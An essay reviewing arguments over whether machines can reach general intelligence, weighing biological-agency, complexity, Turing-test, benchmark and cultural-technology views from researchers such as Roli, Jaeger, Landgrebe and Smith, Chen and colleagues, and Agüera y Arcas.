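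Roli and colleagues argue that nobody could list all of an object's uses in advance, because the uses depend on what people will want and what else they will have to hand. An engine block can drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack a coconut on one of its corners. One use also doesn't follow from another. Someone who knows that the block is heavy enough to hold down papers can't infer from this that its corners could crack a coconut.

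The last step concerns algorithms, which here means any procedure that a general-purpose computer can carry out. A programmer has to specify the objects, properties and operations that a program will work with, and Roli and colleagues hold that the program can then only combine them. They compare this to building with Lego, where the bricks allow a vast number of models, but someone with sticky tape and a cutter can build things that the bricks alone do not allow. Similarly, a planning program could work out that an engine block will open a coconut if the programmer had already done most of the discovering by telling it that the block has hard, sharp corners, that coconuts are breakable, and that breakable things break when they hit hard, sharp corners.

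Roli and colleagues conclude that AI based on algorithms will never be generally intelligent, because algorithms, unlike organisms, cannot find new affordances. They extend this argument to mathematics. Andrew Wiles described proving Fermat's Last Theorem as stumbling through a series of dark rooms and finding the light switch in each. Roli and colleagues hold that no algorithm could have any of the insights Wiles described this way.

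### Uses that nobody listed

The argument's weakest step is from "nobody can list the uses in advance" to "no algorithm can find them". Programmers only have to specify what a program can sense and do, and how it should learn from the results, without listing what it will discover.

Roli and colleagues reply with the example of a robot that has to open a coconut using only an engine block. The robot moves about at random and bumps into things. They argue that it would have no way to know that "hard and sharp" matters, or whether it was getting any closer. Because the early steps bring no measurable improvement, it cannot improve gradually as a network does under gradient descent. They say success would be "blind luck over some unknown time scale".

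But if the robot could succeed by luck, an algorithm can find the new use, and the difficulty is how long it takes. Learning can shorten that time. Suppose the robot can take 100 actions and needs the right three in the right order. A blind search has a million sequences to try. If nobody has told the robot about engine blocks, but it has watched stones break nuts and learned that hard edges break brittle shells, it might narrow the plausible actions to five at each step, which leaves 125 sequences.

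A person who cracks a coconut on an engine block probably works out how to do it from things they already know. The robot worked out its answer the same way, so anyone who says it found nothing new for that reason would have to say the same of the person.

Roli and colleagues argue that in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, the data and the training set-up fix a network's categories in advance, even if nobody writes them down. In one sense that is true, since a camera with a million pixels, each with 256 levels of brightness, can produce only 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different images. But those images include a recognisable picture of every tool that anyone will ever invent. Human eyes also have a limited number of light-sensitive cells, so a limit this loose does not separate machines from people. Roli and colleagues do not establish a tighter limit that applies only to machines.

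Proponents of this view have some evidence from artificial evolution. Tierra and Avida are simulated worlds in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Parasites evolved in both, but Roli and colleagues report that such simulations always stall at some level of complexity, which they attribute to a lack of real agency. Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, takes the same two simulations as proof that evolution is as creative on computers as in nature. The simulations do stall, but the simplicity of their worlds could explain this equally well. A program in Avida can use only the resources its programmer has defined, while a robot in a real kitchen isn't limited in this way.

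Programs can already pick out some unconventional tools. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020) describes an algorithm that ranked household objects and stones by how well they would chop wood, shovel dirt or paint a wall. Language models are weaker at this than their other abilities would suggest. *CreativityBench* (2026) tests whether they can find new uses for objects by reasoning about parts and properties, using a database of more than 150,000 notes on the possible uses of about 4,000 objects. Larger models did better only up to a point, and models with strong general reasoning were not reliably good at the task. This is a weakness, but the affordance argument implies that models should not be able to do the task at all.

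Drawing on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, Roli and colleagues also concede that computer models might capture most of what an organism does, and that people can always extend a model to cover a behaviour it missed. They claim that some behaviour will always be left over. Even if that is true, general intelligence does not require a machine to do everything that any organism might ever do, since no human can do that either.

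### Goals of one's own

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) places more emphasis on agency, the capacity to act on one's own behalf. Jaeger proposes renaming the field "algorithmic mimicry" because, in Jaeger's view, programs imitate the results of thinking without thinking. Jaeger draws three contrasts between organisms and algorithms.

The first argument for this view is that organisms make themselves and so have their own goals, while an algorithm gets its goal from someone else. Even a language model has a task that people chose for it, such as completing text.

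The second contrast is embodiment. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one computer can run many programs. A cell has no such division, because its genes encode the enzymes that read them, and those enzymes work only once they have folded inside a cell that they help to maintain.

For the third, Jaeger borrows the terms "small world" and "large world" from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, such as chess, the rules define every possible problem. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and they must identify a problem before they can solve it.

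The point about embodiment is biologically sound, but it applies equally to liver cells and brain cells, so it cannot explain intelligence by itself. The contrast between worlds is less sharp than it looks, because a brain receives only signals from its nerves, much as a robot's program receives only numbers from its sensors. Jaeger accepts that perception may involve some encoding, but answers that an organism builds its own senses, whereas engineers have to supply a robot's. This answer returns to the first contrast, on which most of the argument depends.

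Definitions of intelligence differ on whether it requires setting one's own goals. Jaeger and Roli and colleagues both use Herbert Roitblat's list of seven marks of general intelligence, which includes reasoning, learning and setting one's own goals. A machine with assigned goals therefore fails by definition. Legg and Hutter's definition measures intelligence by success at achieving goals, whoever chose them. Anyone who accepts a definition like theirs will want to know why an assigned goal should make a machine worse at solving problems.

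Any situation has endless features, and an organism must pick out the few that matter. In support of this view, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that nothing can be relevant to a system that does not want anything. But an assigned goal also makes some things relevant. If your task is to open a coconut, hard edges matter and colours do not. A lawyer can find the decisive clause in a contract for a client whose aims the lawyer does not share. Lawyers have goals of their own, such as earning a living, but those do not help them find the clause.

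It is also unclear whether a bacterium's goals are its own in the required sense. Natural selection produced its attraction to sugar before it existed, much as training gives a network its tendencies. The remaining difference is that a bacterium that chooses badly may die, while people can erase and reload a program without harming it. Jaeger and colleagues hold that true motivation can come only from being fragile and mortal. That may bear on whether anything could matter to a machine, but it does not explain why a machine that cannot die should be bad at tasks such as algebra.

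Jaeger and colleagues add that goals, actions and affordances shape one another, so an algorithm has nothing fixed to start from. Yet the weights of a neural network also depend on one another, and gradient descent adjusts them together. In a 2023 paper, Jaeger notes that programs that can rewrite their own rules can reproduce the circular organisation of living things, but argues that any such simulation would be incomplete.

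### The argument that minds are too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion from mathematics. In the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) argue that machines can never equal human intelligence. They reason that computers run algorithms, algorithms implement mathematical models, and nobody can construct an adequate model of a mind because minds are complex systems. Among other things, this means that a mind's parts and their interactions keep changing, and that it never settles into equilibrium. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compare a machine's version of the mind to a weather forecast, which only partly reproduces the weather.

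Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) puts the point in terms of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. Its example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble from Ole Peters's work on economics. Each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round. But a player with one win and one loss has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original stake, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, a typical player has about 50 cents after 100 rounds, while a few enormous winners raise the average to about $13,000.

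In machine learning, a low average error on past data guarantees a low average error in future only if the future data come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up as often as before. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic and always produces new kinds of situation, and that the guarantee therefore never applies to it.

Landgrebe and Smith's own example shows a gap in this argument. The gamble is non-ergodic, but its odds never change, so a program could learn them from a few hundred rounds and correctly work out that most players will lose. Landgrebe and Smith say real complex systems are less regular than the gamble. In that case the difficulty comes from changing rules, and non-ergodicity alone does not establish it. Nor does the lack of a guarantee of success mean that a program will fail. People have no guarantee either, yet Landgrebe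 and Smith say human brains respond adequately to new situations without preparation.

In a review of the book's first edition, the philosopher Simon (2023) asks what "adequately" means here. If coping with storms and stock markets requires accurate long-range prediction, people cannot cope with them. If rough approximations are enough, computers can use them too, and computer models are arguably our best tools for dealing with hurricanes.

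Simon also distinguishes copying one particular brain from building a different system with human-level intelligence. Nobody can predict to the minute when a hurricane will reach land, but a simulation can behave like a hurricane. The same distinction limits one of Landgrebe and Smith's replies. Some physicists and philosophers argue that a computer could in principle simulate a brain, because a brain is a physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this would require the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. This is a strong objection to copying a particular brain exactly, but a machine could be generally intelligent without being such a copy.

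Landgrebe and Smith made an earlier version of their argument, which was easier to test, in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They claimed that no mathematical model could capture how people behave in dialogue, and therefore that no program could emulate it. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, so either the premise was wrong or "dialogue" has to mean something more demanding than such conversations.

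### Would a self-maintaining robot qualify?

If general intelligence does require life, a machine might still meet the requirement by making and maintaining itself. *Robot Metabolism* (2024) takes a small step toward such a machine with robots built from a few kinds of simple module. According to Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots*, the robots can grow and repair themselves by taking in parts from their surroundings or from other robots.

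These robots still need ready-made parts. *Self-Concern Across Scales* uses this to distinguish self-replicating robots, which build copies of themselves from supplied materials, from self-producing systems, which make their own components. A cell, for example, can turn sugar into part of its membrane. But the difference is partly one of degree, since humans cannot make vitamin C and have to get it from food.

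*Enacting Plant-Inspired Robotics* describes a condition for agency used by enactivists, who think that cognition arises from a living body's interactions with its surroundings. A robot would have its own agency only if its interactions with its surroundings helped keep it in existence. Plants meet this condition, but today's robots typically do not, however much information they process.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, replace the single line between organisms and machines with four properties that researchers could test for separately:

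- autonomy, or rebuilding the parts and processes that hold the system together
- goal-directedness, or acting to stay viable
- agency, or adjusting behaviour in anticipation of what may happen
- open-endedness, or changing the range of things that the system can do and aim for

A system could have some of these without the rest. López-Díaz and Gershenson count having one's own purpose as evidence of life, but they do not think it alone separates every organism from every possible machine.

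None of this requires natural selection. If chemists designed a cell from scratch and it began to make and repair itself, it would have goals in Roli and colleagues' sense without any ancestors. Roli and colleagues accept that their argument might not apply to robots made from living cells, and Jaeger predicts that artificial general intelligence, if anyone creates it, will come from a biology laboratory. But nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch, as López-Díaz and Gershenson point out. So if this view is right, evolution is still the only known route to general intelligence.

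### Biology as a source of designs

Other researchers accept much of this biology and treat it as guidance for engineering. Dehghani (2017) calls evolution's success a blueprint for engineers to copy in *Design of the Artificial*. Pezzulo and Levin (2026) develop the idea in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*. They define intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means, a definition they credit to the psychologist William James.

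By that definition, living tissue can be surprisingly intelligent. Researchers have produced tadpoles with eyes on their tails, and the tadpoles can learn from what they see even though the nerves from these eyes connect to the spinal cord rather than the brain. Flatworms put in a barium solution lose their heads, then grow new ones that tolerate barium. They do this by changing the activity of a handful of genes out of tens of thousands. Their ancestors had never faced this problem, so they had not evolved a specific solution to it.

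Pezzulo and Levin say that today's AI has little to match this. They trace it to five design principles:

- Every part of an organism, down to the single cell, has some autonomy.
- Bodies assemble themselves from parts that are already active.
- Organisms continually rebuild their abilities.
- They make use of their bodies and of physical constraints.
- Their parts constantly signal to one another, which lets goals of the whole guide the parts.

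Engineers could try to build any of these into a machine, and Pezzulo and Levin hold that intelligence can exist in many materials.

Zare goes further and proposes dropping gradient descent and reward. Instead, self-maintaining programs would compete for limited computing energy, and those that processed information efficiently would survive. The proposal is theoretical, and nobody knows whether it would produce intelligence or stall as earlier simulations did. If it worked, it would show that general intelligence can arise from artificial life, but not whether it can arise without life of any kind.

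### What would count against the view

The view combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that programs are not agents in the biological sense, which looks true of current language models because they do not make or repair the chips they run on. The second is that nothing without such agency can be generally intelligent, which a machine's performance could refute.

*The MacGyver Test* (2017) proposes a suitable experiment, in which researchers would give a machine a problem it cannot solve with its initial knowledge and watch whether it explores, learns and finds a solution. *MacGyver* (2023) later tested people and language models on 1,683 problems that call for unconventional uses of objects, but only in words. Success in a physical test with newly invented objects would be harder to dismiss. If robots regularly found good uses for these objects that nobody had described,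 the affordance argument would be wrong.

The claim that mathematical insight is beyond algorithms also becomes harder to maintain each time a program proves a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests built from constantly renewed material, kept out of the training data, will show that machines cannot cope with anything absent from their training. They have good reason to ask for fresh tests. When OpenAI examined 138 problems from a popular programming benchmark that a strong model had not solved consistently, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the benchmark's solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith accept that failure on flawed tests does not prove machines incapable. Given their prediction, success on sound tests would count against their view.

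Roli and colleagues also consider whether an algorithm might imitate an agent so well that no experiment could distinguish them. They would still prefer their account of agency, because it also explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That is a good reason for biologists to keep the concept of agency. But such an algorithm would learn and solve unfamiliar problems as well as an organism does, which is all that general intelligence requires.

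## The view that machine learning is already a second route

Some researchers think that today's large language models can already learn and solve unfamiliar problems as people do. On this view, evolution stopped being the only known route to general intelligence sometime in the past few years.

### Language as a way into everything else

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that machine learning had already produced general intelligence. They call a system narrow if it can do only the tasks its engineers had in mind. IBM's Deep Blue was narrow because it only played chess, and a program trained on fifty tasks is still narrow if it can do only those fifty.

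Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from instructions, matters especially for generality. It lets a language model attempt anything that someone can describe to it. In one of their examples, a request asks for "equiantonyms" and defines them as opposites with the same number of letters. "Love" and "hate" would qualify. The model can try this without any training on equiantonyms. They also point to the models' range of topics, tasks and languages, and to their use of images and sound as well as text.

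Agüera y Arcas explained this breadth to Musser by calling language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Musser points out that this isn't true of people, since brain damage can destroy someone's language and leave them able to do maths, play chess and compose music. But those cases show that people can reason without language. Agüera y Arcas's argument depends on the claim that nothing could learn to predict the whole range of human writing without also learning to reason, which these cases don't test.

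The models of 2023 made simple arithmetic mistakes and invented court cases. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted this and compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could run many kinds of program. They treat generality and level of ability as separate. That leaves a gap in the argument, because a system that attempts every task and fails at most is general without being very intelligent. A later version of the argument therefore also required depth.

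### Turing's imitation game

The later version starts from Turing's imitation game. Turing thought that settling "Can machines think?" by how people commonly use the words would amount to holding an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with a test. In the form researchers now use, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and then has to say which is the person. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

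Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the Turing test on four systems with five-minute conversations. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, over the real person in 73% of its games. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from how often they picked the people it played against. They picked ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's own words into questions, 23% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o 21% of the time.

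GPT-4o and ELIZA scored about the same on the test, even though only GPT-4o can translate and write software. A short chat evidently measures how human a system seems much more than what it can do. Passing or failing the test is therefore only weak evidence about whether a system has general intelligence.

### The argument in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues concluded that it does. The four authors work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. They begin with a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks a human can do.

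In practice this means breadth and depth. Johnson, writing for the authors' university, explains breadth as ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth as strong performance within them. Chen and colleagues rely on clear cases rather than saying how much of each is enough. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". Humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not, so one can ask which a language model is more like.

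Chen and colleagues then reject four requirements that people often add to general intelligence. It doesn't require perfection, since experts make mistakes, or universal mastery, since nobody can do every cognitive task. It doesn't require superintelligence, which no human has, or a humanlike mind, because the human brain may be only one of many designs that work. They also argue that particular flaws don't rule out general intelligence. Language models state falsehoods with confidence, but people have false memories and still count as intelligent.

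The evidence falls into three increasingly demanding levels. The Turing-test level covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. In February, Chen and colleagues credited the leading models with the first two. Their argument doesn't depend on the third, since very few people reach it.

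The last step is an inference to the best explanation. We cannot directly observe whether other people understand, so we infer it "from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving". Chen and colleagues say that we should judge machines in the same way. General intelligence would then be the best explanation of what the models do.

### Announcements from OpenAI and Nvidia

Two company leaders said something similar in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman personally believed that the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was now a "mission concept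 or spiritual concept" and no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

Days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived (Duprey, 2026, *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*). Nvidia had made the more than 100,000 chips used to train Astra. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that Huang had already announced AGI in March, citing popular AI agents. In August he told investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, although the word "general" is supposed to exclude systems that are intelligent only for certain tasks.

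A commercial interest doesn't make either statement false. But a "spiritual concept" provides no test that a model could fail, so these announcements add little to the evidence about what Astra can do.

### Disagreements about the word

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", even in people. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the exchange that followed. LeCun gave the example of chess, where limited memory keeps people from searching many lines of play. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that a brain could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He added that the important fact about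 chess was that people had invented it, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues answered that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Arithmetic supports this. A rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of a hundred yes-or-no facts has to cover 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Most such rules have no pattern, so the only way to know one is to memorise all 10³⁰ answers, which no brain or computer could store.

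Hassabis and LeCun are each right in their own sense of "general", but neither sense helps much here. Hassabis's is too broad, because a 1980s home computer with unlimited time and memory would count as general, since it could run any learning program. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous, suspects that much talk of general intelligence confuses human abilities with the idea of a universal computer. LeCun's sense is too strict. If nothing finite can be general, then evolution did not produce general intelligence either, and there is no first route to compare machine learning with.

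Despite their quarrel, both men thought language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, according to Fortune's (2026) January report from Davos, which also said that Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" AGI. They said this before Astra, and Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about two weeks later. Hassabis and Chen's group both call humans generally intelligent, so they disagree about how much of the human range machines cover, or how much they need to cover to count as generally intelligent.

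That second difference is about where to put the threshold, and no experiment can settle it. The blog post *Turing cycles* describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the question in *Nature* can be yes in one sense and no in another. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig likewise recommend a scorecard with many dimensions.

They also warn that a threshold can come from the marking. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model has the same chance of getting each digit right. As that chance rises, the model's score depends on whether the examiner gives credit for single digits:

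| Chance of getting each digit right | Score with credit for each digit | Score if only whole answers count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% |

Under the stricter marking, the model seems to go quickly from hopeless to competent, although its accuracy on single digits has improved steadily. Any date given for the arrival of general intelligence will depend partly on choices like this about how to mark answers.

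Other objections add a condition to the definition. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish prescriptive criticisms, which require a system to be built in a certain way whatever it can do, from empirical ones, which are predictions that systems built in another way will fail. Good test results can refute only the empirical kind. Tech Policy Press' *The illusion of AGI or what language models can do without thought*, for instance, describes intelligence as an inner state involving doubt, a state that no test score could establish.

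Chen and colleagues say that intelligence doesn't require a body or goals of one's own. Their examples are Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering accurately but only when asked. Will Conner, a reader of Daily Nous, objected that Hawking was an embodied human with goals. Another reader, Daniel Story, pointed out that the argument defines general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do but later dismisses some of those tasks, such as controlling a body, as human-centred requirements. Chen and colleagues could keep a narrower version of their conclusion, limited to tasks done through words, images and software.

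Their reply about learning is weaker. Critics complain that language models need vastly more data than a child does. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than we do from far less reading. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. The two are equal at chess, but if both took up Go, most people would expect the faster learner to master it sooner. General intelligence includes the ability to learn, so slow learning counts against a system unless it can learn new things quickly after its training is over. In-context learning is some evidence that language models can do this.

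Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that Astra did nothing Goertzel couldn't do, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. As an objection to human-level general intelligence, Goertzel's remark grants a lot, because a machine that could do whatever an experienced researcher can do would easily meet the standard.

### Whether the same answers show the same abilities

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, expands on their reply in *Nature*. They argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour, so the right output doesn't show that a system has the corresponding capacity. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then sort new pictures, but nobody concludes that pigeons can reason flexibly about people.

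Their main evidence about machines compares how people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give confident ratings, even when the material included warnings about the uncertainty.

The difference is real and matters to anyone who relies on the ratings. But the researchers found it by looking at more of the models' behaviour, specifically their confidence and the reasons they gave. Further tests would likewise show what the pigeons cannot do. So the experiments support a warning against judging from a few outputs, but they don't show that a system could match people across the whole range of tasks and still lack the ability. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claim that current systems are unreliable on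 unfamiliar problems and over long tasks, which further testing can check.

They add that, according to one forecast, AI will raise economic productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and that few firms report meaningful returns. Chen and colleagues regard profitability as a possible result of general intelligence, not part of it. Firms can also take years to reorganise around a new tool, so slow returns are weak evidence of how capable the tool is.

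In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin defends the stronger claim that behaviour alone can never establish intelligence. He imagines a look-up table that stores a suitable reply for every possible conversation. The table would give perfect answers without being intelligent.

This is persuasive as a point about definitions, but the table can't explain how real machines work. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible sequences of 100 tokens, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model fits in a data centre, so it must work out most of its replies by some method that needs less storage. Maudlin knows that the table is impossibly large, and says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being so big. But that assumes the models are unintelligent, which the argument was meant to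 establish.

### Whether a known mechanism explains the answers

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter in *Nature*, objects to comparing people and language models as if both were black boxes. Nobody fully understands how human minds work, so intelligence is the best available explanation of what people do. But engineers built language models and know their operating principle, "statistical optimization of token prediction". Vannacci holds that this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to infer intelligence unless someone finds behaviour that the mechanism cannot account for. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version in Italian, Vannacci adds that a system can be too complicated to trace step by step without being mysterious in principle.

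Token prediction explains too little. A small language model that writes nonsense and a large one that solves olympiad problems both learned to predict tokens, so this shared mechanism cannot explain why only the large one solves the problems. To explain the difference, one needs to know what the larger network learned to do, not just its training objective. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* argument, says in Johnson's article that "we do not understand why we were successful".

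Vannacci's test also could not be passed by any machine, because a program's mechanism accounts for everything it does. If neuroscientists one day explained every human action by the behaviour of neurons, the same test would imply that intelligence had never been needed to explain what people do. Most of us would say that the neuroscientists had discovered how intelligence works. Vannacci could answer that humans are intelligent by definition, because the concept comes from them. But then the objection would rest on the meaning of the word, and it would no longer matter that the machine's mechanism is known.

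### Whether behaviour is as good a guide to machines as to people

Maudlin has a better argument than the look-up table. A glance is enough to identify fruit in a grocery shop, but not if you know someone has been stocking the shelves with convincing imitations. Similarly, conversation is good evidence that a stranger is intelligent partly because you already know the stranger has a human brain and grew up among people. Chen and colleagues say we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have for the models. Maudlin's argument explains why that can be reasonable, since we have this background knowledge about people but not about machines.

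The same behaviour can also be weaker evidence of general intelligence in a model than in a person. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledge that when a person passes a law exam, we assume they can handle related questions and many other tasks, whereas developers may have trained a model closely on that type of exam. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* observes more generally that one skill often predicts similar skills in humans, but not in today's AI.

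Suppose that a person or model with broad ability in a subject has an 80% chance of passing a hard exam. Suppose also that a person without that ability has a 1% chance, while a model without it has a 40% chance because it has trained on thousands of similar questions. Passing then multiplies the odds of broad ability by 80 for the person but only by two for the model. If the odds were even before the exam, the probability of broad ability rises to about 99% for the person and 67% for the model.

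More exams can make up the difference. Ten passes that each double the odds would raise them by a factor of about a thousand if the exams are independent. They are not independent if the training data covered all ten, since whatever helped the model pass one without broad ability would help it pass the others. Many good results on questions that resemble the training material can therefore be weaker evidence of broad ability than a few on new kinds of problems.

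The uneven abilities of machines also make their failures harder to interpret. An adult who fails at something very easy probably cannot do harder tasks of the same kind, but a language model sometimes can. The silly mistakes that critics collect and the exam results that supporters collect are therefore both weaker evidence about a machine than they would be about a person. A fair assessment of a machine needs a wide sample of unfamiliar tasks, chosen before anyone knows how the machine will do.

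## The view that machine intelligence is derived from evolved minds

Even if a language model passed every fair test of general intelligence, people would still have written its training text, designed it and created its training tasks. Some researchers conclude that such a model extends evolution's route to intelligence rather than opening a second one.

People who think machine intelligence is derived from evolved minds reach that view in two ways, and they disagree about whether language models are intelligent at all. One group, mostly social scientists, regards the models as a tool that lets people use what other people know. Agüera y Arcas, who thinks the models already have general intelligence, regards life, brains and AI as stages of a single process.

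### A technology for passing on culture

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) puts language models in the same class as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a co-author, explains the term "cultural technology" on a blog signed CRS (2025). An idea can get from one mind to another only through something outside both, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. A cultural technology changes how ideas make that passage. Print made copies cheap, and a language model gives readers new combinations of what many people have written.

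Farrell and colleagues compare a language model to a market price. The price of a metal reflects conditions in mines, ports and factories that no buyer could investigate, but it leaves out nearly all the detail. A language model likewise condenses more text than anyone could read. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is therefore dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi make this a claim that researchers can check. Researchers with access to a model and its training text can trace some of its output to particular documents and their authors.

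Farrell and colleagues also argue that language models are not intelligent agents. People and other animals observe a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and form new goals. Cultural technologies pass on what these agents have already discovered. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could one day do what these agents do, since brains do it, but deny that more data and computing power will turn a language model into such a system.

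The comparison with print and markets is better evidence about where language models' abilities come from than about what those abilities are. Language models have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, which a library catalogue cannot do. Farrell and colleagues expected the models to be least accurate in rare or entirely new situations. That may often be true, but a model that is less accurate in new situations can still do more than a catalogue.

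Agüera y Arcas offers an explanation of how a summary of human writing could do more than repeat it. When Crockett (2025) asked him, in the interview *Is There Anything "Artificial" About Artificial Intelligence?*, about the objection that language models are just statistics, he brought up and accepted the writer Ted Chiang's description of ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of the web, meaning a compressed copy that has lost detail. But compression can require understanding, for the same reason that no real machine could be Maudlin's look-up table. There are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another. A network without room for them all has to find a procedure, which will also work for pairs that never appeared in the training text.

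The network still learned the procedure from examples that came from people, who had invented multiplication long before. A model can understand something and still have learned it from human writing.

### One process from bacteria to AI

Agüera y Arcas sets out the other form of the view in the book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He defines intelligence as the ability to model the world, oneself and others well enough to predict what they will do, and so to last longer. This definition is far broader than general intelligence, since every living thing meets it, including bacteria.

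The argument begins with the claim that life has always involved computing. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, in *AI Is Evolving*, take this from the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out what a complex organism needs to reproduce. It must contain instructions for building itself and a mechanism that can read, carry out and copy them. These are also the requirements for a general-purpose computer.

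Agüera y Arcas also claims that life becomes more complex mainly when separate things merge, a process biologists call symbiogenesis. Simple cells merged into complex ones, complex cells formed bodies, and people formed societies. With each merger, more parts computed in parallel. He expects people and machines to combine next.

An experiment by Agüera y Arcas's team at Google supports the beginning of this story. The researchers filled a computer with thousands of "tapes", each a string of 64 random bytes. A byte can take 256 values, and eight were instructions in a tiny programming language, so an average tape began with only two instructions. The computer repeatedly picked two tapes at random, joined them, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and separated them again. After a few million rounds, self-copying tapes appeared. Agüera y Arcas told MIT's Poggio Lab that, surprisingly,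 this happened even with random mutation switched off.

The experiment shows that copying can start without anyone designing a copier, but the result is far from general intelligence. In the same interview, Agüera y Arcas said that the theory still needs rigorous mathematics and that only a minority of biologists see mergers as the main driver of evolution.

The claim about AI itself relies on the idea of a major evolutionary transition, which comes from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. The book's tenth chapter, online as Antikythera's *10 Evolutionary Transition*, gives three features of such a transition. Things that could once reproduce separately now reproduce only as a whole, the parts divide the labour, and a new way of storing and passing on information appears. People and AI systems divide labour, and a network's weights are a new way to store information. But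 people can still have children without AI, and language models have never reproduced on their own.

Agüera y Arcas could answer that city dwellers already depend on machines for survival. The Antikythera chapter describes a hypothetical nuclear explosion in space that destroys most electronics in the United States and leads to mass death. The Pirahã, an Amazonian people who live by hunting and gathering, would hardly notice. But city dwellers depend on pumps, power stations and lorries much more than on AI. In *What Is Intelligence?*, a published conversation with Bratton, Agüera y Arcas was asked for a criterion and suggested how much a change matters on a planetary scale. AI may well meet that standard, which is much looser than the biologists' three features.

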